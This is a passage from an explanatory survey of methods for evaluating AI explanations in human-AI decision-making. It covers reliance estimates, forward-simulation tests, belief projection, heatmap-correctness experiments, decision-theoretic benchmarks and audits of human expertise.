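| AI with contrast to the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| AI with contrast to the predicted answer | 47% |

Participants learned more from contrasts with the predicted answer than from ordinary explanations (*p* = 0.02). The advantage of predicted contrasts over contrasts with a random answer was less certain (*p* = 0.09), and they did not differ significantly from contrasts with the participant's own answer. While the AI was helping, participants were right 56% of the time with predicted contrasts and 58% with ordinary explanations. An experimenter who measured only the accuracy of assisted decisions would have missed the difference in learning.

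The model is a fairly crude measure of belief. It correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions also matched the expert's choice for 60% of new characters, although real participants were right only about 30% of the time. The model had learned what many choices had in common, which averaged out individual mistakes. For the explanations, Buçinca and colleagues therefore used the answer the model ranked highest among those that differed from the expert's. This estimates the most common mistake, which may not be the one a particular participant would make.

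Showing people a predicted answer can also change what they choose. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they picked the rival answer more often if the screen had mentioned it. This happened about equally often whether the rival answer was predicted or random, so an explanation that addresses a supposed misconception can give people an idea they didn't have.

The model also makes the overreliance figures harder to interpret. When the simulated AI had to make an error, it gave the wrong answer that the model ranked as most popular. Many participants might have chosen that answer without any advice, so the 58% who gave it may not all have been following the AI. The loss of accuracy on these cases is easier to interpret. People were right 29% of the time without AI and 14% with it.

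An experimenter who only needs to know how many people switched to the AI's answer can estimate this from a comparison group. Let *u* be the share of unaided people whose answer matches the AI's prediction, and *s* the share among people who see the prediction. If seeing the prediction never makes anyone abandon an answer that matches it, then reliance, the share of people who switch among those who would have disagreed with the AI, is (*s* − *u*)/(1 − *u*). For example, if the AI predicts "above", and 40% of unaided people and 70% of people who see the prediction give that answer, then 60 of every 100 people would have disagreed unaided and 30 of them switched, so reliance is 50%. The assumption looks reasonable for many tasks. In the data from Spillner and colleagues, people abandoned an answer that matched the AI's in only 0.68% of cases. A strange explanation could make this more common.

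An experimenter can estimate what each participant would have answered without the AI by having her judge some cases alone and others with the AI. A statistical model then estimates her ability from the cases she judged alone, and the difficulty of every case from other people's unaided answers. If the model gives her a 90% chance of being right about a case on her own, but she gives the AI's wrong answer, she probably followed the AI. She never has to commit to an answer and then revise it. However, the method provides only a probability, and it assumes that she thinks about a case the same way whether or not the AI's answer is on the screen.

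### Expertise as a rough stand-in

An easier approach is to compare experts with novices and assume that the experts have better intuitions. Valerie Chen and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced child-welfare workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior workers more often investigated further themselves. But senior workers may differ from junior ones in confidence and authority as well as in what they know about families.

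Test scores can be more informative about expertise than self-ratings. Spillner and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge of the subject and found no clear link between those ratings and the time people spent on the AI's advice. On the exercise task, Buçinca and colleagues found that a self-identified kinesiology expert scored 96%, compared with an average of about 32% for lay people.

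However, people with the lowest scores on a short test usually owe those scores partly to bad luck, so their scores would be expected to rise on a second attempt even without help. Valerie Chen and colleagues measured knowledge by accuracy on the 16 unaided cases. The five participants with the lowest scores averaged 43.8% alone and 52.5% with examples. The researchers took this as a sign that examples help people who know little, but the same rise could have occurred without the examples.

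Greater expertise does not always lead to better use of explanations. Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge as a negative influence on appropriate reliance, citing work by Morrison and colleagues in which an explanation could be wrong even when the AI's answer was right. An expert is more likely to notice the faulty explanation and may then reject the correct answer, whereas a novice may accept both.

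Experimenters also can't tell what people believe from their level of expertise. Two estate agents with 20 years of experience may disagree about how much a balcony adds to the price, and the same bar chart will reassure one and alarm the other. To predict their reactions, an experimenter has to ask each agent how much they think a balcony adds.

### Beliefs about the task and beliefs about the AI

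When a participant rejects the AI's prediction for the truck driver, she may be confident about what drivers earn, or she may think the AI is bad at this task. First answers and feature weights don't distinguish between these reasons, so experimenters also need to measure what participants think of the AI.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both kinds of belief in 240 people. Participants worked with what they believed was the same AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, in random order. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten cases. For each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They repeatedly rated their own ability and the chance that the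 AI would be right on the next case.

Participants' expectations of the AI carried over between tasks. Those who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task expected about 3 points more of it at the start of the next. This could partly be because some people are generally more optimistic about AI. But when Biswas and colleagues left the earlier ratings out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's expectations. Optimism cannot easily explain that result, because the order of the tasks was random.

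Within each task, people adjusted their expectations only about half as much as they would have under Bayes' rule, so an early impression of an AI can last well into an experiment. If participants use two AIs or see two kinds of explanation in turn, their experience with one may affect how they treat the other. Experimenters should therefore vary the order and ask about expected accuracy at the start of each part.

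Participants' beliefs about the AI and about themselves had separate effects on their choices. In an analysis that included both, rating the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and rating oneself 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Participants had to choose without seeing the AI's answer to the case, so they had to rely mostly on their general opinion of it. That opinion may matter less when people can see a prediction and its explanation and compare them with what they know.

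Participants who are told how accurate the AI is may not believe it. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. At the end, these participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, and those given no figure estimated it at 67%. The two groups also revised their probabilities similarly.

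## Testing whether people can predict the model without using task knowledge

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output for new cases. Knowing how accurate the model is doesn't necessarily let someone do this. Lage and colleagues used forward simulation in their experiments about aliens. Chacha Chen and colleagues' first theorem shows that explanations can help people predict the model's output even without task knowledge.

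Suppose a participant studies 20 profiles with the model's predictions and a bar chart for each. She notices that education has the longest bar almost every time, and that the model predicts "above $50,000" for nearly everyone with a degree. She then sees new profiles without charts and guesses the model's prediction for each. If people who studied the charts guess more accurately than people who studied the same profiles without them, they learned something about the model from the charts.

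### How task knowledge inflates the score

The test can mislead when participants know the task. If the model is right about 90% of the profiles, a participant who knows everyone's income can predict its output with 90% accuracy by giving the true answer each time, without having learned anything about the model. Another participant who has worked out that the model relies on education, and predicts from that alone, might score only 80%.

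Partial task knowledge also helps people predict the model. A participant might predict the model's answer to a two-option question by giving her own. If she is right in a fraction *h* of cases, the model is right in a fraction *a*, and their errors are unrelated, her answer matches the model's in *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) of cases. With *h* at 70% and *a* at 90%, she scores 66%, but with *a* at 50%, she scores 50% regardless of *h*. Experimenters can therefore remove most of this advantage by testing people on equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong.

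Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined this remedy with two others:

- They balanced the test cases by both the model's prediction and the true answer, so a participant could not beat 50% by always giving the true answer or by always saying "above".
- They measured how well participants predicted the model before they saw any explanations, because people also learn about a model from its predictions alone.
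- They tested participants on cases whose explanations they had not seen. LIME's display, for instance, included the model's estimated probability, from which anyone could read off the prediction.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each student studied 16 examples with true answers and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for up to 32 new cases. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.

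Hase and Bansal also tested counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicts the model's output for an altered version. The explanation of the original case can stay visible because it does not directly reveal the answer for the altered one. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction.

The experiment covered five kinds of explanation, for models that judged film reviews and incomes. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the model correctly 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (*p* = 0.014). Explanations that compared a case with a typical example improved counterfactual simulation by about 10 points (*p* = 0.032). No other kind clearly helped. Both gains are uncertain. They come from 20 overlapping comparisons, about one of which would be significant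 by chance, and most combinations of explanation and data type had only a few students.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that everyone worked without explanations first, so practice could explain any improvement. Practice probably added little, because people who saw a combination of all the explanations improved by only 0.3 points on the income task. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much practice helped.

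### People expect the AI to agree with them

When people predict what an AI will answer, many seem to start from their own answer. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. They showed people a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which label an AI would choose. The AI mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs. One group of 76 people saw only the photograph. Another 66 also saw examples of both categories with heatmaps, a form of feature attribution that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

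A person who knew every true label and expected the AI to agree would always predict its answer correctly when it was right and never when it was wrong. The group without explanations showed a weaker form of this pattern, predicting correctly 85.3% of the time when the AI was right and 32.5% when it was wrong. With explanations, accuracy was 78.9% when the AI was right and 44.0% when it was wrong. The explanations therefore made people more likely to expect a mistake, even when the AI was right.

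Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how often the AI is right in the test. The first row of the table gives the reported averages. The other two rows are estimates that assume people would have reacted to right and wrong predictions in the same way.

| Share of test cases the AI gets right | Predicted correctly, no explanations | Predicted correctly, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
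| One-third (the actual experiment) | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Half | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% |

With a 90% accurate AI and no balancing, an experimenter would have concluded that the explanations made people worse at predicting it. The middle row shows why a balanced test still needs a comparison group. People who had seen no explanations and received no feedback would have scored 59%, not 50%. They picked the true label 85% of the time when the AI was right but 67% when it was wrong, probably because some images confuse both people and the AI. The formula above assumes that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's.

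The effects of familiarity are further evidence of projection. The more familiar the two categories were, the better people predicted the AI when it was right and the worse they predicted it when it was wrong. Heatmaps weakened both effects.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) turned this idea into a formula in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They propose that people first expect the AI to choose as they would, then compare its heatmap with the regions they would have pointed to for each label. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the similarities between the heatmap and people's own regions for the two labels, seeing the heatmap multiplies people's odds that the AI chose the first label by exp(λ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). The constant λ measures how strongly people respond to a mismatch.

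In a made-up example, a participant thinks there is a 70% chance the AI will label the image "barn". The heatmap highlights the weathervane, so it has a similarity of 0.2 to the regions people mark for "barn" and 0.7 to those they mark for "flagpole". If λ is 4, her odds on "barn" shrink by a factor of about 7.4, which lowers her estimate to 24%.

The researchers measured each part of the formula with a different group of people. Without heatmaps, 41 participants expected the AI to choose the true label in 73% of trials, although it did so for only 30 of the 89 images. Another 137 people outlined the regions they thought important for one of the two labels. A further 46 predicted the AI's choices with heatmaps visible. The heatmaps raised prediction accuracy by 14 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it slightly when the AI was right.

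Across images, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with how often these 46 people predicted the AI correctly. Some of that correlation must come from the first group's guesses, which the formula starts from. But including the comparison of regions significantly improved the fit (*p* = 0.006).

The outlines measure relevance intuitions for each image. They help predict how people will read a heatmap, so forward simulation with familiar images still partly tests what people believe about the task.

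Researchers now also run these tests on explanations language models give for their own answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. To save the cost of human participants, some researchers have a second language model make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model it evaluated helped a separate model predict that model's answers to related questions. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation. For example, a stand-in could use its own task knowledge to answer the question and expect the other model to agree.

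### Curves that nobody can classify by eye

Balanced tests and comparison groups correct for task knowledge. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead designed a task in which participants had no task knowledge to use. They wanted to find out whether people understand a model better when a heatmap shows more accurately what the model used, as developers of explanation methods usually assume.

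The 200 participants each completed 20 training trials and then 20 test trials. In each trial, they saw a wavy curve with unlabelled axes and a heatmap marking the stretches that influenced an AI's classification, and they predicted whether the AI would put the curve in class A or class B. They learned the AI's answer after each prediction only in the training trials.

There was no real AI. The researchers built each curve and its heatmap in three steps:

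1. They generated a random walk of 200 points, a line that wanders up and down by chance.
2. They added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, 30 points wide, at a random place.
3. They highlighted that place on the heatmap, with added noise and blurring to make it look like the output of a real attribution method.

Random walks naturally have peaks and valleys about as large as the added ones, so people could not easily find the important stretch by eye. The curves did not represent anything, so outside knowledge could not help. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so it could stay on the screen during the test without revealing the answer. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

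The researchers made heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlight sideways. At 85% correctness, the highlight covered 85% of the added peak or valley and a little of the curve next to it. Nothing else about the heatmaps changed, and each participant saw only one level of correctness.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in test | Could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
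| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at both 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more, which would be two extra errors in 20 trials. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but this comparison was inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

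Baer and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap don't matter. A steady decline would fit the results about as well, because the estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% are similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), and by 70% people's accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

Some participants learned to predict the AI and others did not, which the averages do not show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others stayed near 50%, so few scored close to the average of 69%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned.

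Even successful participants often failed to describe what the AI was doing. When the researchers asked what distinguished the two classes, only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps mentioned local peaks or valleys. Of the 23 high scorers among those 51, 12 stated the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 were probably not just lucky, since a guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it, or their answers may have been too vague for the researchers to count.

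Self-ratings alone would have overstated how well participants understood the AI. At 55% heatmap correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, although the group's average accuracy was close to chance. The ratings correlated modestly with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct and almost not at all at the other correctness levels.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them. Participants also could not detect any AI mistakes, because the AI's answers were always correct by design.

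### When people can recognise the picture

Earlier studies with photographs found no clear link between the correctness of a heatmap and its usefulness. Baer and colleagues suspect that people in those studies could make up for a poor heatmap by recognising what was in the picture.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to test six kinds of heatmap by forward simulation. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. They repeated this twice with new images. Some participants studied the images without heatmaps, and others studied them with heatmaps unrelated to the model.

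In one task, a model used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. Half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong, so people who relied on recognising the animals would predict its answers no better than chance. By the last session, people who had studied the best kind of heatmap predicted the model with 84% accuracy, compared with 63% for those who had studied without heatmaps. In another task, with two plant families that have similar leaves, three kinds of heatmap helped, but by less. None helped people predict a model that often confused two species of fox.

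A common measure of a heatmap's correctness is how much the model's confidence falls when the researcher removes the highlighted pixels. This measure did not predict which heatmaps would help, and some of the highest-scoring ones were among the least useful. But the six kinds of heatmap also differed in appearance and complexity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness. The leaf task was not balanced either. Someone who learned from the examples to tell the two families apart could predict an accurate model without knowing what it looked at.

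Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. A highlighted ear, for example, does not show which ear shape the model associates with which fox. Baer and colleagues' participants similarly had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered, which may be why so many failed even with perfect heatmaps.

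Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, instead asked 320 lay people whether an AI's label for a photograph was correct. This question tests whether people understand the model's errors, but they can often answer it by looking at the photograph. With everyday objects, people were right 72.4% of the time when they saw the AI's label and confidence, 72.6% when they also saw a heatmap made from the AI, and 72.1% when the added heatmap came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the AI.

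People also often judged correctly when the heatmap missed the object. Their accuracy correlated at most weakly (0.22) with how well the heatmaps located objects. But location is an imperfect measure of whether a heatmap is correct, because the model may really have used the background, as with the huskies.

Most people know much less about dog breeds, and their accuracy on this task was 61.7% with only the label and confidence. None of the four kinds of visual explanation improved it, and two made it significantly worse. This fits the second theorem of Chacha Chen and colleagues, under which people need task knowledge to find a model's errors in its explanations. But Nguyen and colleagues could not control how much each participant knew about dogs.

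### Predicting the AI and making good decisions

Few people use an AI in order to predict it, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, argue that success at predicting an AI may not carry over to decisions made with its help. Their two experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat exceeded a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised, and participants saw both styles.

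In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
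| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

People predicted the AI equally well with either style, but when they made their own decisions, seeing similar plates helped them resist its mistakes (*p* = 0.01). Preferences reversed between the experiments, and the decision-makers preferred the style that left them more vulnerable to its errors. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

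They attribute the difference to effort. Someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can just glance at the recommendation. When 11 people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while making decisions, eight preferred similar plates as explanations, like most people in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but the sample is too small to establish this.

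However, the prediction experiment was a weak test of what people knew about the AI. Participants could see the true answer, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, well above the actual average. They could also see the explanation of each case. The results of the two experiments are more alike than they appear in the table, because the styles did not differ significantly in overall decision accuracy. They differed only on the meals where the AI was wrong, about six per person. A balanced test without visible explanations might have revealed a difference in what people had learned from the two styles.

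Their point about attention still holds despite these problems. People cannot learn about a model from an explanation they don't read, and Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely look at explanations.

Baer and colleagues accept that predicting an AI differs from deciding well with its help, but they argue that prediction is a minimal requirement. If explanations cannot help people predict an AI in a controlled setting, where no other knowledge is available, those explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

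Forward simulation tests, which measure whether people can predict a model's outputs, are reasonable for explanations that are supposed to work by teaching people how the model behaves. A developer who can't predict which emails a model will mislabel doesn't understand its fault well enough to guard against it. But some explanations help in other ways. If an AI shows its route through a maze, a person can check that route without being able to predict the AI's answer for the next maze. Such an explanation could fail a forward simulation test and still improve the person's decisions.

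## Calculating how much an explanation could have improved decisions

If a bar chart raises participants' accuracy from 70% to 73%, experimenters need to compare that gain with the highest accuracy anyone could have reached using the information on the screen. Three points is most of the possible improvement if that maximum is 74%, but only a small part of it if the maximum is 95%. Experimenters who know what participants would have answered without the AI can estimate this maximum and work out why participants fell short of it.

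### Benchmarks from unaided answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats each decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's unaided answer and the AI's. An ideal chooser sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in cases of that kind, and picks the better bet. She still loses some bets, because she doesn't know the correct answer. The framework uses four scores:

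- The rational baseline, *R*₀, comes from always using the same source, whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate overall.
- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the ideal chooser's expected score.
- *R*ᵣ is the best score an ideal chooser could expect if she had to side with the AI in a fixed share *r* of disagreements.
- *B* is the participants' actual score.

*R* − *R*₀ is the most that choosing case by case could add. The framework measures the participants' shortfall against it, setting *r* to their own reliance:

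- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵣ) / (*R* − *R*₀)
- discrimination loss = (*R*ᵣ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss from siding with it in the wrong cases.

One example has 200 two-way choices, split evenly between two kinds. In the first kind, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 60%. In the second, the person is right 50% of the time and the AI 90%. The person's errors are independent of the AI's.

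| Who is right | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 45 |
| Only the person | 32 | 5 |
| Only the AI | 12 | 45 |
| Neither | 8 | 5 |

The AI alone is right in 150 cases, so *R*₀ is 0.75. An ideal chooser trusts herself in the first kind of case and the AI in the second. She gets 80 + 90 = 170 answers right, so *R* is 0.85. She sides with the AI in 50 of the 94 disagreements, or about 53%.

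A participant who also sides with the AI in 53% of disagreements, but at random, scores about 0.70. Her reliance loss is zero, because an ideal chooser with the same reliance would score 0.85. Her whole shortfall is discrimination loss, which is 147%, above 100% because she does worse than the AI alone. An explanation that showed her which kind of case she was looking at could raise her score by 0.15, but telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix the problem.

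However, discrimination loss depends on more than skill. The next table shows three people who follow the AI at random, each at a different rate.

| Sides with the AI in | Actual score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% of disagreements | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0% | 147% |
| 80% of disagreements | 0.73 | 0.79 | 57% | 63% |
| All disagreements | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |

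None of them can tell good advice from bad. Discrimination loss decreases down the table only because someone who nearly always follows the AI has fewer choices left to get wrong. An explanation that only made people follow the AI more often could therefore appear to have improved their discrimination. To check for this, an experimenter can also calculate what participants would have scored if they had followed the AI just as often but in randomly chosen cases.

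Estimating the benchmark from real data is harder because every hotel review or exam question is different. If the experimenter treats each text as a separate category, the ideal chooser effectively learns the answer from the data and picks the right source whenever either is right. In the example, this would raise the benchmark from 0.85 to 0.935. Grouping similar cases gives a more cautious estimate. The paper mainly uses the first method and reports that its conclusions also hold with the second.

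### Three experiments reanalysed

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* first reanalyzes an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only marginally above the baseline. Even an ideal chooser would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the experiment could have shown little complementary performance with any explanation.

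Participants who saw heatmaps and those who were told the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. The paper suggests that the accuracy figure helped them tell when the AI's judgment was better than their own. This is puzzling because the figure was the same for every review, but it may have led people to follow the AI when they were unsure of their own answer.

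The second experiment is the LSAT task of Bansal and colleagues, who suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Participants beat the baseline with every display, but closed only a small part of the gap to the benchmark. They sided with the AI somewhat more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either that or the loss from over-reliance. The paper concludes that explanations for this task should help people tell when the AI is likely to be right or wrong, rather than change how much they trust it in general. The size of the remaining gap is less certain, because the main method gives the ideal chooser some benefit of hindsight.

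Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, so their similar scores meant that they fell further short of what they could have achieved. Answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss.

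That result needs checking because the researchers report the opposite in an appendix that repeats the analysis with grouped cases. There, they write that showing the prediction immediately improved reliance loss. One of the two statements is probably a slip. People who see the prediction immediately also give no unaided answer, so their reliance has to be inferred.

### Three values of an explanation

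The framework above measures how well people choose between two answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* instead compares three quantities to determine what an explanation could add. In the table, *R*(…) is the score of an ideal agent who has only the information in brackets and knows how it relates to the correct answer. The figures are invented for the income task, with half the people earning more than $50,000.

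| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most any agent could gain | *R*(profile) − *R*(nothing) | 90% − 50% = 40 points |
| Human-complementary value: what people's decisions do not yet reflect | *R*(profile) − *R*(people's decisions) | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Behavioural value: the measured effect | score with explanation − score without | 74% − 70% = 4 points |

The calculation starts from a person who knows nothing about the individual case, unlike the rational baseline in the earlier paper. "People's decisions" means the decisions people make with the AI's prediction but no explanation. In the example, the chart adds four of the 20 points still available.

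The first quantity does not depend on the explanation, because an ideal agent can already get all the information from the profile. If this quantity is low, the experimenter should choose another task. To compare particular explanations, the paper calculates how well an ideal agent would do with the explanation alone, and how much the explanation would add to people's decisions.

For Lai and Tan's fake reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Examples and heatmaps could each supply 40% to 50% of the theoretic value without the text. They could supply 26% to 39% of the value that people's decisions lacked. Accuracy rose by 10 points with heatmaps (95% interval 7 to 13), 8 with examples (4 to 11), and 7 with heatmaps that highlighted words at random (3 to 10).

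The random heatmaps contained no information about the AI's reasons, yet they produced most of the gain that real ones did. Compliance with the AI would explain this. Lai and Tan had found that people accepted the AI's answers more often with a random heatmap than with the prediction alone, and more often still with a real one. The behavioural value is a difference in accuracy, so it cannot rule out compliance as the cause of the gain.

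The human-complementary value has a related weakness. The calculation adds the explanation to people's decisions but leaves out the prediction that was also on the screen. If people ignore good predictions, an explanation that only restates the prediction will seem to add a lot of value.

In Bansal and colleagues' task of judging the sentiment of reviews, the only explanations that could have improved people's decisions were those of the AI's top answer for book reviews. The measured effects of explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. The paper argues that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted this disappointing result. That is plausible, but the researchers made the calculation after the results were known.

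The other two applications involved no experiment with people. One used hospital records and chest X-rays to study a hypothetical decision about a biopsy for heart disease. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise, and no biopsy scored 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score possible without any information about the patient. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the doctors' decisions reflected hardly any of the useful information. However, the researchers inferred these decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiology reports, so the result is weak evidence about how doctors decide. Similar cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP scores, but no explanation on its own added much to the decisions.

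In the last application, the decision was whether a small language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name. The potential value stopped rising after three features, when the explanation alone came within about 4% of the maximum. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions in place of a human judge. Its accuracy rose by two points with three features and by four points with five features, so it gained only a little of the potential value.

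### Potential and actual gains in a house-price experiment

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* points out that an AI's value to a person depends on what the two know jointly, which testing the AI alone cannot reveal. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* tested this idea in its house-price experiment with 421 people. The researchers labelled two of each house's six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to hide their meaning. One AI used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. Both AIs were off by about 14% on average. But the researchers calculated that an ideal agent who already had the participants' own estimates could reduce its error by a further 4.6 percentage points with the first AI, compared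 with 2.0 with the second.

The six-feature AI reduced participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points compared with their unaided estimates, and the four-feature AI reduced it by 6.0. The reduction varied more between explanations than between the two AIs. With the six-feature AI, it was 6.0 points without an explanation, 5.9 with SHAP scores, and 6.9 when the display also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With the four-feature AI and the same highlights, it was only 5.3 points.

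If the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that without highlights, the four-feature AI helped slightly more than the six-feature one (about 6.3 points versus 5.9). People therefore gained from the AI's extra information only when highlights showed them where it was. The researchers had created that extra information by disguising the features, so a real AI may offer less of it.

The same paper reanalysed an experiment on detecting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information that an ideal agent could have used, and decisions people made on their own contained about 15%. Decisions by people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so most of the information in the AI's predictions was missing from the final decisions.

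### Testing whether people know something the model does not

An explanation can help people correct a model only if they know something relevant that the model does not. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is not enough to tell whether they do, because a person can know an important fact that the model lacks and still make worse predictions overall.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that avoids the comparison. The test pairs cases that have the same model inputs, then repeatedly swaps the expert's decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert uses no information beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all of the swapped sets, the expert must be using other information.

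They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients. Only 55% of their decisions were right, mainly because they sent home just 24% of the patients who did not need to stay. Admitting only patients with a risk score above 1 would have been right in 60% of cases, and would have missed only slightly more of those who needed care.

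Yet the doctors had information that the score leaves out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in two. It would have made no difference in the other pairs, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The doctors may have known, for example, which patients took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

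Alur and colleagues rounded the nine characteristics as in the risk score, so some of the doctors' advantage might come from knowing the exact test results. However, they found similar results with other definitions. The test also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. This is a concern in a hospital, where a patient who goes home cannot receive an urgent procedure that night. They reduced the problem by also counting deaths and readmissions within 30 days.

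Few cases are identical when the input is an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a set of models cannot usefully tell apart, and check whether human judgements still predict the outcome within a group. They compared eight leading models with three radiologists who had looked for a partly collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models classified 148 of the X-rays as showing the condition, and within this group the radiologists' answers were related to whether the lung was actually partly collapsed.

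How much this is worth depends on the decision. The published rates imply that the condition was present in 106 of the 148 X-rays, so the models were right about those 106. Two of the radiologists were right about 107 and the third about 97. When the first radiologist contradicted the models, she was right 18 times out of 35. She had information, but following her instead of the models would have gained only one correct answer. That gain would be worth more if false alarms were worse than missed cases.

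The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently, not from extra facts about the patient. Some of that advantage may be an artefact, because the "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share a habit that the models haven't learned, the habit will count as information in the test.

An experimenter can use these tests to find out whether participants have anything to contribute before she spends money on testing explanations. The tests do not identify what participants know, or show that an explanation would prompt them to use that knowledge.

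### When a decision counts as flawed

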